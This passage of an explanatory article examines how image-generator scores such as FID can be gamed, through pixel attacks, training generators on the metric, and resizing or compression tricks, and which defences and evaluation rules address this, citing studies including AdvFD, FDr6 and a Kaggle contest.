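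No one appears to have published a test of the opposite case, in which small changes lower R-FID. The existing figures allow a rough guess, because the square root of a Fréchet distance behaves like an ordinary distance between two sets. Under FID, changes of up to 0.01 moved the photographs by √7,929, or 89, which is 55 times the distance between StyleGAN2's faces and real ones (√2.65, or 1.6). Under R-FID with κ at 128, the same changes move the photographs by 2.1, only a fifth of the 10.7 between the generated and real faces. Changes of up to 0.02 move them by 9.6, or nine tenths of that distance. This estimate mixes two datasets and assumes that moving towards a target is no harder than moving away from the start. It suggests that R-FID would stop changes of two or three pixel levels but perhaps not changes of five.

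### What R-FID costs in ranking generators

The same large gap makes R-FID less useful for comparing ordinary generators. Alfarra and colleagues scored StyleGAN2's faces at several truncation settings, where lower settings give cleaner but less varied faces.

| Truncation setting | FID | R-FID, κ = 64 | R-FID, κ = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 21.81 | 98.3 | 119.9 |
| 0.9 | not reported | 90.0 | 113.7 |
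| 1.0 | 2.65 | 88.1 | 113.8 |

Going from 1.0 to 0.7 multiplies FID by eight but raises R-FID by only 5 to 12%. The robust network does detect the difference. With κ at 128, the two sets of faces score 9.9 against each other, while two halves of the real photographs score 0.006. But the difference has little effect on R-FID because both sets of StyleGAN2 faces are much further from the real ones than from each other.

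Alfarra and colleagues take this gap as evidence that R-FID is better than FID at separating generated images from real ones. But R-FID doesn't match what viewers see very well, because it scores good StyleGAN2 faces worse than heavily blurred ImageNet photographs (though against a different reference set). They also criticise FID for scoring faces better at a truncation setting of 1.0 than at 0.7, although the faces at 0.7 have fewer artefacts, but R-FID ranks the two settings the same way.

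R-FID also looks steadier in percentage terms because it starts from a higher score. When Alfarra and colleagues altered StyleGAN2's random inputs to make its faces worse, FID rose about twelvefold, from 2.65 to 31.68. R-FID rose only 43%, from 113.8 to 162.8, although that was a larger increase in points. They didn't compare R-FID's ranking of different generators with human judgements, so how useful it is as an everyday score is unknown.

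### Scoring in several feature networks

A pixel attack follows the gradient of one network. In a network with different weights, the same tiny changes may not align with the gradient and may act like random noise, which moved a feature about 500 times less in the earlier example. But networks that have learned similar things can be vulnerable to the same changes.

Yang and colleagues provide the most complete evidence on what carries over, though from training generators and not from pixel attacks. They trained pMF-B on one feature network at a time and computed its ratio to real validation images in all six networks of FDr6:

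| Trained on | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP2 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 |

Training on ConvNeXt halved the Inception ratio, and training on Inception cut the ConvNeXt ratio by a third. ConvNeXt is therefore a weak check on a generator trained to minimise FID. Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2 made the Inception ratio worse. Gains may carry over between Inception and ConvNeXt because both learned ImageNet's labels or because both are convolutional networks, and this experiment cannot tell which. The selection attack cannot either, since its gains carried over to some ImageNet classifiers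 but not others.

Feature networks may miss the same changes in images even when they weren't trained on the same labels. In *F?D*, Kabra and Balakrishnan made 1,427 synthetic faces and a set of near-copies of each, which differed from it in one attribute, such as a hat or the skin tone. They varied how common the attribute was in one of two sets of faces and measured the Fréchet distance between them using six feature networks. In a separate test, they blurred one region at a time in real photographs. Inception and SwAV both learned from ImageNet photographs, but only Inception used the labels. Both responded most to hats and hardly at all to blurred eyes. Two networks trained on faces also missed blurred eyes, noses and mouths, while CLIP and a face-recognition network detected them.

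FDr6 averages ratios because raw distances differ so much in scale between networks. *HistoFID* (2026), a study of microscope images of tissue, found that the raw Fréchet distance for the same comparison varied about thirtyfold across six networks. The spread is wider in FDr6, where real validation images have a distance of 0.04 in MAE features and 56.87 in ConvNeXt features.

Adding networks makes a pixel attack harder, but perhaps not by much. The six networks in FDr6 give 7,296 features per image, and their separate means and covariances have about 4.9 million distinct entries. That is only 2.3 times as many as Inception's alone, and far fewer than the 9.8 billion pixel values that an attacker can set. An attacker who knows all six networks can add up their losses and follow the combined gradient, though this would probably need larger pixel changes. Nobody appears to have published such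 an attack. Berthet and colleagues present their results in Inception features only, so we don't know whether their altered copies would have improved in any other network.

### When the panel becomes the target

Yang and colleagues proposed FDr6 and, in the same paper, trained on three of its six networks with their SIM objective. Gao and colleagues therefore also report the average ratio over the three networks that SIM leaves out (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP). *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) uses the same split.

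The split changes some rankings. BAR-L never trained on these Fréchet distances, and the other generators below trained on SIM:

| Generator | FDr6 | Average of the three held-out ratios |
|---|---|---|
| BAR-L | 3.57 | 3.35 |
| pMF-B | 3.50 | 4.49 |
| JiT-L | 3.24 | 5.46 |
| JiT-H | 2.65 | 4.44 |
| pMF-H | 1.89 | 2.69 |

pMF-B, JiT-L and JiT-H all beat BAR-L on FDr6 and lose to it on the held-out networks. pMF-H wins on both, so training on half the panel doesn't always give a misleading result. But a panel score is hard to interpret unless developers disclose which of its networks they trained on.

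Even the held-out half becomes less independent once researchers use it to choose settings. Yang and colleagues expect further gaps because they doubt that six networks capture everything a viewer notices. They ran their human study partly to check whether FDr6 was just "a broader but still hackable automatic metric".

### A feature network that changes during training

Gao and colleagues' remedy for Fréchet hacking, AdvFD, adds a trainable fourth network to the three fixed ones in SIM training. The new network starts as a copy of Inception and keeps training alongside the generator in two alternating steps:

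1. Update the generator to lower the Fréchet distances in the three SIM networks and, with a smaller weight, in the trainable network. The feature networks stay fixed during this step.
2. Freeze the generator and update the trainable network to raise the Fréchet distance between its features for real and generated images. This happens once for every two generator updates.

If the generator has learned to produce an artefact in a way that doesn't affect Inception's features, the trainable network can increase the Fréchet distance by learning features that respond to the artefact, and the generator then has to remove it. This resembles a GAN, except that a GAN's discriminator usually scores each image, whereas this network outputs features whose mean and covariance are used to compute the Fréchet distance.

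In the second step, the network could raise the Fréchet distance without limit just by producing larger numbers, because multiplying every feature by c multiplies the distance by c². In the earlier example with real values 2 and 8 and generated values 3 and 5, the distance is 5. Doubling all four values raises it to 20, although the images haven't changed.

Gao and colleagues prevent this by whitening the features. They subtract the real mean μ_r from each feature vector f and multiply by the inverse square root of the real covariance:

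(Σ_r + εI)^(−1/2) (f − μ_r)

The constant ε, set to 0.001, avoids dividing by almost zero in directions where the real features hardly vary. In the example (ignoring ε), whitening subtracts 5 and divides by 3. The distance becomes 5/9, and it stays 5/9 if all the original values double. The network can then raise the distance only by changing how the generated features differ from the real ones. In practice, whitening cancels such rescaling with a slight delay, because the method uses running averages of the real mean and covariance.

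On JiT-B, training collapsed without whitening. The trainable network's features grew by several orders of magnitude, FID rose to 10.69 and the held-out average rose to 40.54. Whitening only the fixed networks' features was not enough, and gave an FID of 13.49 and a held-out average of 21.66.

The full method did better than two other additions to SIM training, PatchGAN and DMD. PatchGAN adds a discriminator that scores small patches of an image. DMD (distribution matching distillation) guides the generator with a teacher model and a learned critic.

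| Training of JiT-B | FID | FDr6 | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM alone | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| SIM with PatchGAN | 0.90 | 5.57 | 8.90 |
| SIM with DMD | 1.77 | 5.90 | 6.75 |
| AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |

PatchGAN improved FID but worsened the held-out average, much like the problem it was meant to solve. DMD's held-out gain is 70% as large as AdvFD's, though Gao and colleagues describe it as limited. DMD's drawback is its worse FID and FDr6.

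The gain seems to come from changing the network rather than adding one. A frozen extra copy of Inception left the held-out average at 8.71, and longer training on SIM left it at 8.63. Starting the trainable network from random weights gave 7.63. Inception is the best starting point, even though generators game it so easily. Gao and colleagues argue that a frozen network always misses some flaws, while a trainable one can change which flaws it detects as the generator changes.

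AdvFD helped most where SIM training had left the most room for improvement. The held-out average fell by 41% for JiT-L but by only about 7% for pMF-H. Gao and colleagues chose the weight for the extra loss that gave JiT-B its best held-out average. This makes the result look slightly better than it should, but all four weights they tried beat SIM alone. They judged the images by eye and didn't run a human study.

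During training, AdvFD protects developers who want better images from fooling themselves. It doesn't provide a fixed public score, because the trainable network ends up different in every run, so two generators would be scored by different networks. If an organiser froze one of these networks and published it, an attacker could follow its gradient as with any other network.

### Rules for submitting and scoring images

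An evaluator can also limit what an entrant controls. The table lists the attack each rule should stop and whether anyone has tested the rule against that attack.

| Rule | Should stop | Would not stop | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score saved 8-bit files | Pixel changes of less than half a brightness level | Slightly larger changes | No |
| Fix the resizing method | Choosing whichever method gives the best score | Attacks designed for that method | Yes, for the choice of method |
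| Draw fresh samples from a submitted generator | Editing or selecting a fixed batch of images | Training on FID; edits built into the generator | Not against these attacks |
| Withhold the feature network | Pixel changes fitted to Inception alone | Changes that carry over to other networks | In one competition, mainly against copying |
| Withhold the reference set | Matching the chance features of a public sample | Matching the population's moments | By calculation only |
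| Ask human raters | Noise images and visible artefacts | Copied photographs; lack of variety | For some trained generators |

### Resizing and compression

The evidence is strongest for the effect of resizing. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2022), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, shrank the same real face photographs from 1,024 to 299 pixels a side with different software. A good method averages over a wider area the more it shrinks the image. The default methods in PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common machine-learning libraries, used a filter of fixed width, which skips many pixels and turns fine detail into false patterns. Photographs resized with such a filter had an FID of about 4.3 against the same photographs resized properly. StyleGAN2's faces scored 2.98 when both the real and generated faces were resized properly, and 7.45 when only the generated faces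 were resized poorly.

Resizing both the real and the generated images with a poor method lowers the score. When the software picked the nearest pixel, StyleGAN2's FID fell from 2.98 to 2.68 on faces and from 65.32 to 55.09 on a set of portraits from artworks. An entrant free to choose the resizing method could therefore lower its FID by 10 to 16% without changing the generator. Parmar and colleagues published a library, clean-fid, that standardizes the method. Proper averaging also makes it harder to hide a second image in the few pixels that a poor method reads, an attack they mention but don't try against FID.

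Compressing the generated images can also lower the FID if the reference photographs are JPEGs. JPEG files save space by discarding detail that people rarely notice, but losing it changes Inception's features. Compressing real 256 × 256 face images at JPEG quality 90 gave an FID of 6.1 against the uncompressed originals. At quality 75, the default in a widely used image library, the FID was 21. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on church photographs stored at quality 75 and got an FID of 4.00. Saving the generated churches at quality 87 lowered it to 3.48. Requiring uncompressed files wouldn't prevent this, because an entrant can compress an image, reopen it and save it in the required format. Parmar and colleagues recommend building datasets from uncompressed photographs instead.

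Rounding to whole brightness levels changed FID by less than 0.01 in their tests, so scoring saved files barely affects honest entrants' scores. The rule might undo the DeepMind attack, but an attacker who knows about it can include the rounding in the optimisation.

### Submitting the generator

*On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, in which 924 teams submitted code to generate pictures of dogs. The code had to produce 10,000 images within nine hours on one graphics processor, with no internet access or pretrained networks. Teams could see a public score based on Inception, but the final ranking used another network, NASNet, and extra dog photographs, and the organisers kept both secret.

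These conditions would also hinder a pixel attack, since the code could not download Inception to compute gradients. But NASNet is another ImageNet classifier, so it may share some of Inception's weaknesses. The organisers chose NASNet because it best separated legitimate entries from those that had memorised training images, and they expected memorisation to be the main form of cheating.

To penalise memorisation, Bai and colleagues measured the distance in feature space from each generated image to its nearest training photograph, then averaged these distances to get a score s. If s fell below a threshold, they multiplied FID by about 1/s, so an s of 0.05 made FID about 20 times worse. The same check should catch noise images that copy the features of training photographs, but not those that copy the features of other photographs. They still had to read the code of the 1,000 best entries.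 Memorisation was the main form of cheating, and methods ranged from submitting the training photographs to building a GAN solely to reproduce them.

Running the code is safer than accepting a folder of images, but it doesn't by itself rule out selection. A generator could store the random inputs that gave the best-scoring set, or produce sixteen faces for every one it returns. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to supply the random inputs, limit computing time and inspect the code. These precautions don't affect a generator trained on FID, because its fresh samples do have a low score.

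A hidden network or reference set becomes less secret with use, because entrants learn something about it from each score. The Kaggle organisers limited this by showing only the public score during the contest and letting each team enter just two submissions for the final ranking.

### Human raters

People are a good check on attacks that don't visibly change the images, because such attacks give raters no reason to prefer the result. But a rater who sees nine images cannot judge the variety of 50,000, and rating realism does not reveal memorisation, because a memorised photograph looks real.

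Detecting small differences also takes many votes. Yang and colleagues hid the generators' identities, randomised which grid appeared on the left and split ties evenly. If their 2,929 votes were spread equally over the six pairings, each pairing got about 490, which gives a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. A study of that size can detect a preference of 55 to 45 but not one of 52 to 48. The true margin is probably wider, because only 17 people voted and each person's tastes affected many votes.
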